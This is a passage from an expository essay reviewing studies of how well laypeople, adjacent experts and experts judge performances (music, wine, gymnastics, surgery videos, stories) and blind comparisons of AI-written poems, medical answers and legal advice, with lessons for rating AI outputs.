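| Mehr and colleagues, second experiment | Winner and runner-up | 45% | 51% | 43% | 50% |
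| Mehr and colleagues, third experiment | Winner and a player eliminated earlier | 68% | 45% | 64% | 50% |
| Tsay (2014), novices | Top-ten and lesser orchestras | 53% | 64% | 61% | 50% |

### Musicians judging outside their own genre

Tsay found that musical expertise made no difference, and so did Mehr and colleagues. But many of their experts may have specialized in a related area rather than in what they were judging. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) point out that Tsay used professional orchestral musicians to judge pianists. In their own study, they separated people who knew the genre from people who only knew music in general.

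One experiment used ten sets of three clips from regional competitions for Japanese high school brass bands. The bands in each set played the same part of the same piece, with camera angles as similar as possible. All 30 bands had won gold awards, which go to roughly the top 30%, but only one in each set had qualified for the national competition. The participants were 171 brass band musicians, 78 musicians with no brass band experience (half of them keyboard players) and 52 people with no musical training beyond school. Each participant got only sound, only video or both, and tried to pick the band in each set that had done best.

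| Participants | Sound only | Silent video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass band musicians | 39% | 37% | 37% |
| Other musicians | 29% | 50% | 32% |
| Non-musicians | 36% | 43% | 38% |

Chance was again 33%. The other musicians, who were the adjacent experts, did much better from silent video than from sound, and they were the only group for whom the difference was statistically significant. The brass band musicians showed no such pattern, and only they reliably beat chance by ear, though not by much.

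The data don't establish that a little expertise is worse than none. Adjacent experts did better with sight than with sound by 20 points and non-musicians by seven, though only 18 non-musicians saw the silent videos. The difference between these advantages is about 13 points, with a standard error of about seven (calculated from the published averages and spreads), so it could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the adjacent experts and the brass band musicians is much firmer, at more than 22 points with a standard error of about five.

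The firmer result suggests that knowing how a good brass band sounds makes a judge rely less on how a band looks, and that other musical training is no substitute. Similarly, in an experiment by Vogt and colleagues, professional violinists and violists did better by ear than people who had never played either instrument, though there were only six professionals. Because a general credential may not protect against surface cues, a company that hires specialists to rate AI outputs should check how closely their specialty matches the work.

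### One bottle, three glasses

Repeated samples can reveal judges' errors without an independent measure of quality. If a judge gives the same wine a bronze medal and later a gold, at least one of the scores is wrong. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested 65 to 70 expert judges this way each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, including three samples poured from the same bottle.

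Only about 10% of the judges scored the three identical wines within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Hodgson found that only about half of the panels based their awards on the quality of the wine alone.

Grouping scores into medals makes the judges look somewhat worse than they were, because a tiny change in score can move a wine across a boundary. For example, *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) describes international rules under which bronze starts at 80 points, silver at 85 and gold at 90. Scores of 84, 85 and 86 would then earn one bronze and two silvers. A move from bronze to gold is harder to excuse, since under these rules it takes at least six points.

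Judges were more consistent in other tastings with repeated samples. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) examined four of these tastings and found that about a third of judges ranked identical wines within one place of perfect consistency, and two-thirds within two places. Their ratings were noisy, but more consistent than chance would produce.

Hodgson's judges were also more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. The size of the quality gap may explain this too. A spoiled or badly made wine is so much worse than the rest that a small error in the judge's perception won't change its rank, but good wines are close enough in quality that the same error can decide which of them gets gold. Raters of AI outputs may similarly agree more about terrible answers than about good ones.

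Noise of this size makes a gold medal weak evidence of a wine's quality. Hodgson (2009) tracked more than 4,000 wines across 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold, but 84% of those winners received nothing at another competition. Winning gold at one competition didn't make a wine any more likely to win gold at another.

An illustration shows how easily luck can produce medals. If every wine had a 12% chance of gold at each competition, and entered five, the share with at least one gold would be

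$$1 - 0.88^5 \approx 0.47$$

which is the proportion Hodgson found. A producer who enters enough competitions can therefore put a gold medal on an ordinary bottle. A developer can do much the same with an AI system by entering it in many small comparisons and advertising the ones it wins.

Wine judges may still be able to tell good wine from bad, despite Hodgson's result. Producers presumably don't send their worst bottles to competitions, so the entries may differ less than wines in general. Judges at different competitions may also want different things from a wine. Within one competition, judges share some standards. According to Bodington, correlations between pairs of judges' scores at the 2019 California State Fair were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

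### False labels and hidden prices

Repeated samples can show that a judge is inconsistent, but not that the judge has a stable bias. A judge who always gives the sweetest wine the highest score would pass Hodgson's test. To find such a bias, an experimenter has to change the suspected cue while keeping the work the same.

Bodington reports a 2014 experiment by Robert Ashton in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines came from California, and rated California wines lower when they believed they came from New Jersey. The wines were the same, so the difference came from the label. Samma and colleagues cite a similar experiment with music by Klaus-Ernst Behne and Clemens Wöllner, in which people evaluated identical sound differently when it accompanied different video. This is stronger evidence of visual influence than Tsay's, because it doesn't depend on a jury.

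Like other surface cues, a label can be useful evidence, especially when the taste is inconclusive. It becomes a problem when it is false, or when the taster is supposed to judge whether the label deserves its reputation. A rater who knows which company produced an AI answer is in the same position, which is a good reason to keep the models anonymous, as Arena does while people vote.

Price is another label. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) analyzed more than 6,000 blind tastings, in which tasters couldn't see the price. According to *Do expensive wines taste better?*, a note on the wine critic Jancis Robinson's website, over 500 people took part and the bottles cost between $1.65 and $150. On average, people enjoyed the more expensive wines slightly less. The journalist Felix Salmon quotes the paper's estimate that if one wine costs ten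 times as much as another, non-experts will rate it about four points lower on a 100-point scale.

Tasters with wine training didn't share this preference for cheap wine, and if anything they liked the expensive bottles a little more. Their enjoyment may track quality better, or they may have learned to like what the market values. The study can't settle which, because price reflects scarcity and fame as well as taste. But the tastings do show that price is almost useless to a layperson trying to find an enjoyable wine.

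Even when the label and price are hidden, other cues can affect how tasters rate a wine. Bodington's review covers experiments in which the color of the lighting and the choice of music changed the ratings given by more than 3,000 novice tasters. Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues found in 2009 that a wine's position in the tasting order affected knowledgeable tasters more than novices, with the first and last wines at an advantage. Nobody has disclosed the order of the wines at the 1976 Judgment of Paris, the blind tasting in which California wines beat French ones, so we don't know how much it affected the results.

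### Reputation, order and agreement in sport

Sports judges can't judge the same routine twice, and they usually know who is performing. *Reliability of judging in Olympic breaking at the 2024 Paris games* (Sato, 2025) reviews research on how knowing the athlete affects judges' scores. In figure skating, Leanne Findlay and Diane Ste-Marie found in 2004 that judges gave more favorable ratings to athletes they recognized. A later study found the same bias in diving. Gymnastics judges' memories of an athlete's earlier performances also affect how they score the current one.

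A skater's reputation is based on past results, so it is good evidence of who is the better skater. It may even help a judge who had a poor view of a jump, since a champion probably landed it cleanly. But the judge's task is to score one performance, and if reputation affects the score, an unknown skater who performs just as well as a champion will lose. Similarly, an AI model's excellent record is a reason to expect good code, but a reviewer who treats it as evidence that a particular piece of code is correct is no longer checking the code.

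If organizers draw the running order by lot, later performers should be as good as earlier ones on average. Any consistent link between position and score must then come from the judging, so researchers can detect the error without knowing who deserved to win. Wändi Bruine de Bruin examined singing and figure skating competitions in *Save the last dance for me* (2005). Bodington reports that she found position effects both when judges scored each performance immediately and when they waited until the end. Immediate scoring therefore does not eliminate these effects, although it spares judges from having to remember every performance.

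Some sports have reduced such influences by telling judges exactly what to look for. In gymnastics, the Code of Points sets a difficulty value for each skill and describes how the skill looks when done correctly. This breaks much of the overall judgment into smaller checks. Training helps with those checks, and international judges detect errors better than national judges or novices do.

Gymnastics panels are therefore very consistent. Sato cites a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.94 to 0.98 for men's artistic gymnastics at the 2009 world championships. Alpha indicates roughly how well a panel's average scores would correlate with those of a similar panel. Agreement was lower on artistry, where the code gives less guidance. At the 2011 world championships, the average correlation between pairs of judges' artistry scores was 0.6.

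These two figures aren't as far apart as they look, because averaging makes a panel more reliable than its members. For n judges whose scores have an average correlation of r,

$$\alpha = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With six judges and a correlation of 0.6 between judges, alpha is 3.6/4, or 0.90. Even in DanceSport (competitive ballroom dancing), where Sato cites a correlation of only 0.48, a panel of six would have an alpha of about 0.85. A panel can therefore have a high alpha even when its judges disagree a good deal.

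High reliability also doesn't mean the judges are right, because a shared bias raises the correlation between them. If every judge on a panel favored famous gymnasts equally, alpha would go up.

Breakdancing at the Paris Olympics may be an example of this. Nine judges compared two dancers at a time, moving a slider towards the better one in each of five categories: technique, vocabulary (the range of moves), execution, musicality and originality. They had no detailed criteria like those in gymnastics. Sato analyzed all 32 men's battles and found that the judges agreed most about originality, with agreement of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their agreement in the other four categories was poor. Earlier studies of skating and other dance competitions had found more agreement about technical categories than artistic ones.

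Sato suggests that originality may have had clearer criteria, or may suit direct comparison better than technique does. He also suggests that the judges knew the winner in breaking is supposed to be the dancer who excites the audience. All nine judges heard the same crowd, so if they took its reaction as a sign of originality, they could have agreed with one another without recognizing the more original dancer.

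## How laypeople, adjacent experts and experts rate the same performances

A grammar test, unlike breaking, has an answer key against which judges can be checked, so researchers can use it to test whether people who do a task badly can tell when others do it well. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question test of standard written English. Four to six weeks later, they invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter and asked each to grade five tests that other students had taken.

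The strong students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students' grades. Strong students misjudged each test by just under two questions on average, and weak students by about three and a half.

The graders knew that the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's, so anyone who could grade them well could work out roughly where their own test ranked. The strong students raised their estimate of their own test from the 70th percentile to the 80th, when it was actually at the 89th. The weak students, whose tests were at the 10th percentile, raised their estimate from the 61st to the 65th. That rise could be due to chance, but they didn't lower their estimate even after reading several tests better than their own. Likewise, a rater may fail to notice that an AI's answer is better than anything she could write.

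This experiment was small, and checking was almost the same as doing, because grading a multiple-choice grammar question requires answering it. Someone who thinks a wrong phrase is correct will choose it on her own test and mark it right on everyone else's. Kruger and Dunning don't claim that all tasks are like this. A basketball coach, for example, may understand the game thoroughly but be unable to dunk. People also need some idea of how to do a task before they can overrate themselves at it, and few think they can translate Slovenian proverbs. A layperson handed a proof in number theory will probably realize that she can't judge it, but the contract rater can read every word in front of her, so she is more likely to think she can judge what she reads.

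Brief training can help people judge answers much more accurately when one rule settles every case, but few kinds of work have a rule that can be taught so quickly. In another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, 140 students tried ten logic puzzles, choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. The weakest quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then studied a lesson of about ten minutes on testing such rules, and all of the students marked each of their own answers right or wrong. On average, the weakest students judged 9.3 of their ten answers accurately if they had studied the lesson and 3.5 if they hadn't.

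### The statistical criticism

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the claim that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. Critics argue that much of it is a statistical artifact, because someone at the bottom of a ranking can overestimate their position by a lot but can hardly underestimate it.

In one of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, 45 students took a test of logical reasoning and, on average, placed their scores at the 61st percentile. If every student had answered "61" regardless of their score, the bottom quarter would have overestimated by 49 percentile points and the top quarter would have underestimated by 25. The actual figures were 50 and 18. The students evidently knew very little about their rank, but these numbers don't establish that the weak students knew less about it than the strong ones.

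Kruger and Dunning had argued that a statistical artifact alone should produce errors of the same size among the lowest and highest performers. In 2002 Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller pointed out that most people also think they are better than average. That raises everyone's estimate, which makes errors larger at the bottom and smaller at the top.

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, defends the effect with studies that use other methods. One sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam whose result they were predicting. The effect shrank somewhat but survived. Sorting by earlier grades addresses the part of the artifact that comes from luck on a single exam, but not the other part, because students who all made the same guess would still produce the pattern however the researchers sorted them.

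A better test is whether weak performers are worse at judging their individual answers. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, built a model in which a person gets a question right with probability p and misjudges her own answer with probability ε. The chance that she thinks she got it right is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

A strong student who gets 90% of her answers right (p = 0.9) and has a 10% chance of misjudging each one (ε = 0.1) will think that 82% are right. A weak student who gets 20% right (p = 0.2) and has a 40% chance of misjudging each one (ε = 0.4) will think that 44% are right, more than twice the true share.

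In the model, people combine these impressions with their prior beliefs about their ability. If those beliefs are optimistic, people can overestimate themselves even when ε is the same for everyone. But a larger ε for weak performers changes the shape of the curve linking true scores to estimated ones. Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and logic experiments with about 4,000 people each, and in both cases the model fitted the data better when weak performers had a larger ε.

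Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski reported in 2020 that people at every level of intelligence misjudged their own intelligence by similar amounts, though Avram Hiller argues that this was probably due to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted people's answers to an IQ scale. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* that people who know little about politics generally admit it.

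The peer-grading result doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, because it compares the grades students gave their peers with those peers' true scores. If luck on the first test put some students in the wrong group, that would only have made the two groups look more alike.

Dunning adds that the effect is strongest when people hold a definite but mistaken theory. Some people confidently say that £100 invested at 5% compound interest will grow to £200 in 20 years, because they add £5 a year, when the right answer is £265. A judge with that theory would mark an AI system's correct answer as wrong, and would be more confident in that judgment than someone who had no idea how interest works.

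### Laypeople rating singers

Most people know how "Happy Birthday" should sound, even if they can't sing it well. Larrouy-Maestri, Magis and colleagues (2015), in *Layman versus Professional Musician*, asked 18 laypeople to rate the accuracy of 166 unaccompanied performances of the song by untrained singers. They compared the ratings with those given to the same recordings in an earlier study by 18 experts, including professional musicians and vocal coaches. They used software to measure how far each sung interval was from the correct size and how often the singer drifted into a different key. These measurements provided a standard that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, which the piano competition experiments lacked.

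The laypeople did well. Their average ratings correlated at about 0.79 with the interval errors and 0.71 with the key changes (ignoring the minus sign, since more errors meant lower ratings). For a panel of just three experts, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.81.

Singers who get intervals wrong also tend to change key, so a judge who notices only one of these faults will seem to notice both. When Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues separated the two statistically, the laypeople's ratings depended on interval errors alone, while the experts gave nearly equal weight to each. The laypeople also disagreed with one another more than the experts did, though they disagreed less when they repeated the task a week or two later. The measured errors explained 81% of the variation in the experts' ratings and 67% in the laypeople's.

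Several things made the task easy. The judges knew the tune and rated only one quality, and the singers' average interval errors ranged from a tenth of a semitone to almost four semitones. The laypeople had also passed a test for tone deafness. They might do much worse with an unfamiliar opera, or with two professional singers who both sing in tune.

### Crowds rating surgeons

Surgeons in training need a lot of feedback, but experienced surgeons have little time to watch videos. Researchers have therefore tried paying large groups of people without medical training to rate the videos online. A systematic review of this research up to April 2021 found 32 studies. Most reported correlations of about 0.7 to 0.95 between the crowd's ratings and those of expert surgeons, but six found a questionable correlation or none.

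Crowds may fail when the surgeons are too similar. Suppose a crowd's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with skill among surgeons who range from beginners to specialists. Squaring 0.8 gives the share of the variance in ratings that comes from skill, which is 0.64, and the other 0.36 is noise. Now suppose the same crowd rates a group whose skill varies only a quarter as much. The variance due to skill falls to a sixteenth of 0.64, or 0.04, but the noise stays the same, so the correlation becomes

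$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.36}} \approx 0.32$$

The crowd is as perceptive as before, but a small study might now find no significant correlation. A developer who tests raters on a mix of excellent and terrible AI answers and then has them compare two leading models should expect the same drop.

One failed study seems at first to fit this explanation. Conti, Brubaker and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourced Assessment of Ureteroscopy with Laser Lithotripsy*, collected 30 videos of residents (doctors in specialist training) breaking up kidney stones with a laser, and 487 crowd workers supplied 2,488 reviews of them. The workers' scores matched the experts' on only one part of the procedure, retrieving the stones. The workers also gave lower scores to residents with more years of training.

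The surgeons were all trainees, so their skill may have varied less than in other studies, though they ranged from their second to their sixth year, which is not a narrow range. The five experts also showed almost no agreement on the overall score (below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is perfect). If that figure describes agreement between pairs of individual experts, the average of all five would be almost pure noise, and even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only about 0.07 with it.

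The crowd may have failed because the videos showed too little. They showed the inside of the kidney through the surgeon's instrument, and Conti and colleagues had to drop the parts of their rating scale that nobody could assess from this view. But the residents may instead have been too similar in skill, and we can't tell from this study which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by comparing crowd and expert ratings across many studies of one operation, with the range of surgeons' skill measured separately.

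### Good technique without the safety step

Even when crowds and experts agree, they may be rating the wrong thing. In keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, the worst common mistake is to cut the main bile duct after confusing it with the smaller duct that leads to the gallbladder. To prevent this, surgeons are supposed to cut only after clearing away enough tissue to see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, which is called the critical view of safety.

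Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, took 160 videos of the operation from public websites and edited each to a minute or less, ending when the surgeon cut or clipped something. Crowd workers watched a tutorial and then rated each video on a general scale of surgical skill and on how completely the surgeon had achieved the critical view. Five expert surgeons did the same for 40 of the videos, ten from each quarter of the skill ranking.

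On the safety step, the crowd's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.89. Videos rated higher for technique also tended to be rated higher for safety (a correlation of 0.77 in the crowd's ratings and 0.71 in the experts'). Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that a crowd's rating of general skill is a good way to find safe surgeons.

But the crowd and the experts both put 16 of the videos in the top category for technique, and only two of these (12.5%) showed a satisfactory critical view, defined as a score of 5 or more. The 16 videos averaged 3.8 for the view from the crowd and 3.6 from the experts. The correlation was high because skilled surgeons came closer to the required view than clumsy ones, but most skilled surgeons still cut before achieving it.

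Laypeople could see that the safety step was missing, despite the surgeons' good technique, when Deal and colleagues explained what to look for and asked about that step specifically. If the researchers had asked only about general skill, the crowd and the experts would have agreed that these 16 surgeons were excellent, and nobody would have recorded the problem. Raters who score AI-written code for overall quality could agree just as closely without any of them checking whether it lets strangers read the customer database.

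Sixteen videos are too few to say how often skilled surgeons skip the step. The true proportion of satisfactory views could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 38%, and surgeons who post videos online may not be typical. Some may also have achieved the view before the clip began. The safety ratings were opinions about a video, so they don't show whether any patients were harmed.

### Expert judges and weak performers

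The studies so far suggest that expertise usually helps, or at least does no harm. An exception is *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers* (Larson and Billeter, 2017), which found that judges with more expertise were more accurate in high-level competitions but less accurate in low-level ones.

They explain this with adaptation level theory, which holds that people discriminate best between things close to what they are used to. Experts are used to nearly ideal performances. Two beginners are both so far from that standard that the difference between them seems slight to an expert, while an intermediate player hears it easily. This is compatible with Hodgson's finding that wine judges were most consistent about wines they disliked, because judges can agree that two wines are bad without being able to say which is worse.

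The theory would also predict that judges have trouble rating work far above the level they are used to, which is the case that matters for overseeing very capable AI. But Larson and Billeter's finding concerns performers below the experts' level, and it may not hold for performers above it.

Larson and Billeter also report that experts give harsher ratings than intermediates or novices, as the theory predicts. In the singing study, however, laypeople gave lower scores than experts. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues suggest that laypeople may compare an ordinary singer with the flawless recordings they usually hear. If so, ratings still depend on what a judge is used to, but training only partly determines what that is.

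### Errors and overall form in gymnastics

Group routines in rhythmic gymnastics are hard to judge because five gymnasts perform at once. In *Judging the Judges' Performance in Rhythmic Gymnastics*, Flessas and colleagues (2015) showed two routines by the Greek national team to ten international judges, ten national judges and ten novices. The international judges detected the most errors, but even the best of them reported only about 40%. Similarly, a reviewer who finds more bugs in an AI system's code than any of her colleagues may still miss most of them.

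Eye tracking showed that novices spent more time looking at the errors they detected than either of the other groups did, which suggests that the international judges' advantage didn't come from looking directly at the errors. They may have used peripheral vision, or known from experience where a routine was likely to go wrong.

People who can perform a skill may judge it differently from people trained to judge it. *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, by Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, compared 23 licensed judges with 23 sports students. None of the judges had ever been able to do a handspring on the vault, while the students could do one but had no judging experience. The paper calls the students laypeople, but they had taken gymnastics courses and were closer to adjacent experts. Both groups scored videos of 20 handsprings after seeing three examples with typical scores.

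The students scored the vaults about a point lower than the judges did on a nine-point scale, but the two groups ranked them in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. They seem to have reached these similar rankings in different ways. Nine specific measurements, such as take-off speed and time in contact with the vault, explained 68% of the variation in the judges' scores and 41% of the variation in the students' (adjusted for the number of measurements). The students' scores followed how closely the whole movement resembled a model handspring.

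These percentages are rough because they come from nine measurements and only 20 vaults. But if the difference is real, the two groups agreed because vaults with a good overall shape usually had good details too. They might disagree sharply about a vault that looked right overall but broke one important rule. Such vaults were probably rare, because Heinen and colleagues used ordinary vaults from training sessions and removed those that weren't typical of a regional competition.

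### Quasi-experts and creative work

Companies that can't afford enough experts often want to know how much expertise a rater needs. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) studied "quasi-experts", people with more experience than novices but no recognized standing in the field. In one study, several groups rated the creativity of 205 short stories by college students. The experts were ten professional writers. The table gives the correlation between each group's average ratings and the experts'.

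| Raters | Correlation with professional writers |
|---|---|
| 12 students doing research on creativity | 0.91 |
| 9 English teachers | 0.86 |
| 10 trainee elementary school teachers | 0.80 |
| 10 trainee English teachers | 0.77 |
| 106 college students (novices) | 0.72 |
| 10 college students, average of 100 random samples | 0.56 |

A dozen students with a background in creativity research could substitute for professional writers as judges of stories, and did better than a hundred ordinary students. Adjacent experts fared worse in the brass band study, in which musicians from other genres relied on how a band looked. Skills from related work may transfer more easily to judging stories than to listening to brass bands.

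The result was different in engineering. Kaufman and colleagues asked 15 engineers with at least ten years' experience, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students to rate pictures of five mousetraps. The engineering students' ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.52 with the engineers' ratings and at 0.96 with the psychology students'. With less than a year of training, the engineering students judged the mousetraps much as laypeople did.

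Kaufman and colleagues conclude that judging technical work takes more expertise than judging creative writing, but their evidence is weak. The correlation of 0.52 is based on only five mousetraps, so it is statistically compatible with anything from −0.67 to 0.96, a range that includes the results for short stories. First-year students are also much less experienced than English teachers, so the two groups of quasi-experts aren't equivalent.

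The ratings of particular qualities still suggest that laypeople may be able to see whether a device works without knowing whether it is an important invention. Psychology students agreed well with the engineers about whether a mousetrap would do its job (a correlation of 0.79), but less about its elegance (0.38) and hardly at all about whether the design opened up new ways of thinking about the problem.

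Poetry provides the clearest case of novices agreeing with each other but not with experts. In an earlier study that Kaufman and colleagues describe, 106 novices rated poems, and their ratings were very reliable as a group (alpha = 0.94), but their average rating correlated only 0.22 with the experts' ratings. The novices evidently shared a different idea of what makes a poem creative, which isn't necessarily mistaken, since the experts were also giving opinions. But an AI system trained on these novices' ratings would learn to write poems that novices like, and experts might rate those poems poorly.

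The most accomplished people don't always make the best panel of judges. Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Maud Hickey in which composers, music theorists, teachers and children rated music that children had composed. The three types of music teacher agreed with one another and with the theorists. The three composers disagreed so much that Hickey couldn't use their ratings.

### Audience prizes and later success

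These comparisons treat the experts as the standard. Some classical music competitions can be used to test the experts too, because the audience votes for its own prizewinner while the jury deliberates. In *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?*, Asmat, Borowiecki and Law (2023) collected results from 370 such competitions between 1979 and 2021, with 2,007 finalists. The jury's winner also won the audience prize 38% of the time.

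That is well above chance, but less agreement than it may sound. With between five and six finalists on average, two random picks would match about one time in five. In *Assessing the Opinions of Experts and Non-Experts*, a summary of the research, Asmat, Borowiecki and Law report that agreement ranged by discipline from 75% in conducting to 27% in piano.

To see whether the jury or the audience chose better, the researchers looked at how the musicians fared afterwards. Winning the audience prize sometimes predicted success in later competitions, but winning the jury's first prize didn't. Other juries decided most of those later results, so the audience was apparently better than the original expert jury at predicting what later juries would choose.

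One possible reason is that a jury is small, usually seven to 13 members, so one forceful juror can sway it, whereas idiosyncratic views tend to cancel out in an audience of hundreds. Juries may also be biased. The average finalist had around an 18% chance of winning first prize, but women were about four percentage points less likely to win than similar finalists, and musicians from the host country about eight points less likely. Neither characteristic affected the audience prize. Asmat and colleagues caution that musical quality is too subjective for them to separate bias from taste.

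Success in later competitions is also a questionable criterion. A first prize can bring concerts, an agent and a recording contract, which leave the winner less reason to keep competing, while an audience favorite who came third still has good reason to try again. If first-prize winners entered fewer competitions afterwards, or harder ones, their later record would look unimpressive however well they played. And, as with Tsay's silent videos, predicting a jury's decision doesn't prove that someone recognized better playing.

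These audiences also differ from typical laypeople because they include musicians' agents, concert organizers and devoted fans, some of whom travel abroad to attend. Television audiences may be less discerning. Asmat and colleagues discuss a study of national contests for the Eurovision Song Contest, in which organizers drew the order of performance at random. The order affected viewers' votes more than those of expert panels.

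### Student ratings of teachers

Student ratings of university teachers allow a similar test with a better criterion, because students' later exam results measure what they learned. Students also see far more of a teacher than a juror sees of a pianist. The main difficulty is that students usually choose their courses, so a popular teacher may attract better students.

The economists Scott Carrell and James West avoided this problem in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), a study of the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students at random to professors for its required courses, and everyone taking a course sits the same exams. Students must then take more advanced courses in the same subjects. Carrell and West could therefore measure each professor's effect on students' results in that professor's course and, separately, in the courses that followed.

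Professors whose students did unusually well in the current course tended to get better ratings, so the ratings partly reflected real learning and not just the professors' charm. But the same professors' students tended to do worse in later courses, which means that students tended to give lower ratings to the professors who prepared them best for more advanced work.

Carrell and West suggest that some professors teach closely to the exam, while others cover the material more broadly and give students a deeper understanding. The second approach is probably harder work, and its benefits appear only after the students have handed in their ratings. Similarly, someone rating an AI tutor's explanation can say whether it seemed clear, but not whether it will help her with next month's problems.

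## Blind comparisons of AI outputs by lay and expert raters

Unlike the Air Force Academy's students, who knew which professor they were rating, raters in a blind comparison don't know who or what produced the work, so they have to judge the work itself. Researchers have run many such comparisons on AI-generated text, though some early ones asked readers who had written a text rather than how good it was.

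### Who wrote it, and how good it is

By 2021, untrained readers could no longer tell human writing from that of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed non-experts stories, news articles and recipes, some by people and some by language models, and found that they did no better than chance with GPT-3's texts. Quick training with instructions or examples raised their accuracy to 55% at most, and the improvement wasn't significant across the three kinds of text.

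Guessing the author is a different task from judging quality. A reader may recognize a language model's writing by a word it often uses, such as "delve", but that word is little evidence of whether the text is good. Someone who doesn't know who wrote a recipe can still notice that it leaves out the flour. In the contract example, an AI wrote both analyses, so even a rater who could always identify AI writing would get no help from that skill in choosing between them.

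Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations that crowd workers had already rated. The two groups ranked the translation systems differently, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The professionals also used a more detailed method, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested whether people could tell AI poems from human ones and which they rated higher. They gave 1,634 people, most of whom rarely read poems, five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the same style. The readers correctly judged whether a person or AI wrote each poem 46.6% of the time, reliably below the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems, five by famous poets and five by ChatGPT. Each AI poem scored higher for overall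 quality than every human poem.

Porter and Machery propose that readers scored below chance because they liked the AI poems, which were easier to understand, assumed that an AI would write worse poems than a person, and concluded that the poems they liked must be by people. If so, the readers got the author wrong because they had a clear opinion about quality.

### What a label does to the same text

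Porter and Machery's readers also gave lower ratings when they were told that an AI had written the poems. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, measured this effect on more ordinary writing. They collected 16,200 choices between a human text and an AI text. Some raters saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw secretly swapped labels. The table shows how often raters chose the text a person had actually written.

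| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an encyclopedia paragraph readable | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarizing a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for an opinion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, raters slightly preferred the AI's texts. Swapping the labels on the same texts moved the result by 32 to 37 points, so the label mattered far more than any difference between the texts. A test in which raters know which work is the AI's may therefore understate how good the AI is.

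### Medical answers that doctors doubted

Testing whether raters recognize better work requires a measure of quality besides their own preferences. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used physicians' assessments. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians assessed each AI answer, and the researchers used these assessments to place 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. They then showed 96 laypeople a mixture of AI and doctors' answers, without naming the source, and asked whether each answer was valid.

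The laypeople accepted 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their acceptance of an AI answer was therefore almost no guide to its accuracy. If they had judged all 150 AI answers in the same way, 58% of those they accepted would have been accurate, compared with 56% overall. Rejection would have been more informative, since about two-thirds of the rejected answers would have been inaccurate, but they would have rejected fewer than one in ten AI answers. They also said they were about as likely to follow the inaccurate advice as the accurate advice.

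Length can't explain why the AI did so well, because all three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words. But readers found the AI's answers easier to understand, and the doctors had often written in haste. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Its reply is smooth and sounds suitably cautious, and a layperson can't tell that it leaves out the cause and the treatment.

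Two features of the study probably make laypeople look less perceptive than they were. An answer went into the low-accuracy group if most of the physicians said "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the doctors', while those who didn't saw no significant difference. Some good answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group. Even so, an eight-point gap between the two groups is very small for a question that could affect someone's health.

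### Legal advice and fact-checks

Laypeople have also preferred AI advice on the law. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people in the UK who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. Unlike the poetry readers, 110 other participants in a third experiment could tell the two kinds of advice apart more often than chance would predict.

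In one case, a neighbor seemed about to knock down a house without permission. The lawyer began with the general rule that demolition needs planning permission. The AI cited a provision on conservation areas, although nobody had said the house was in one. A careful reader could notice the unsupported assumption without legal training, but would need some training to know whether it mattered. The experiments measured how willing people were to act on the advice, which doesn't establish whose advice was better.

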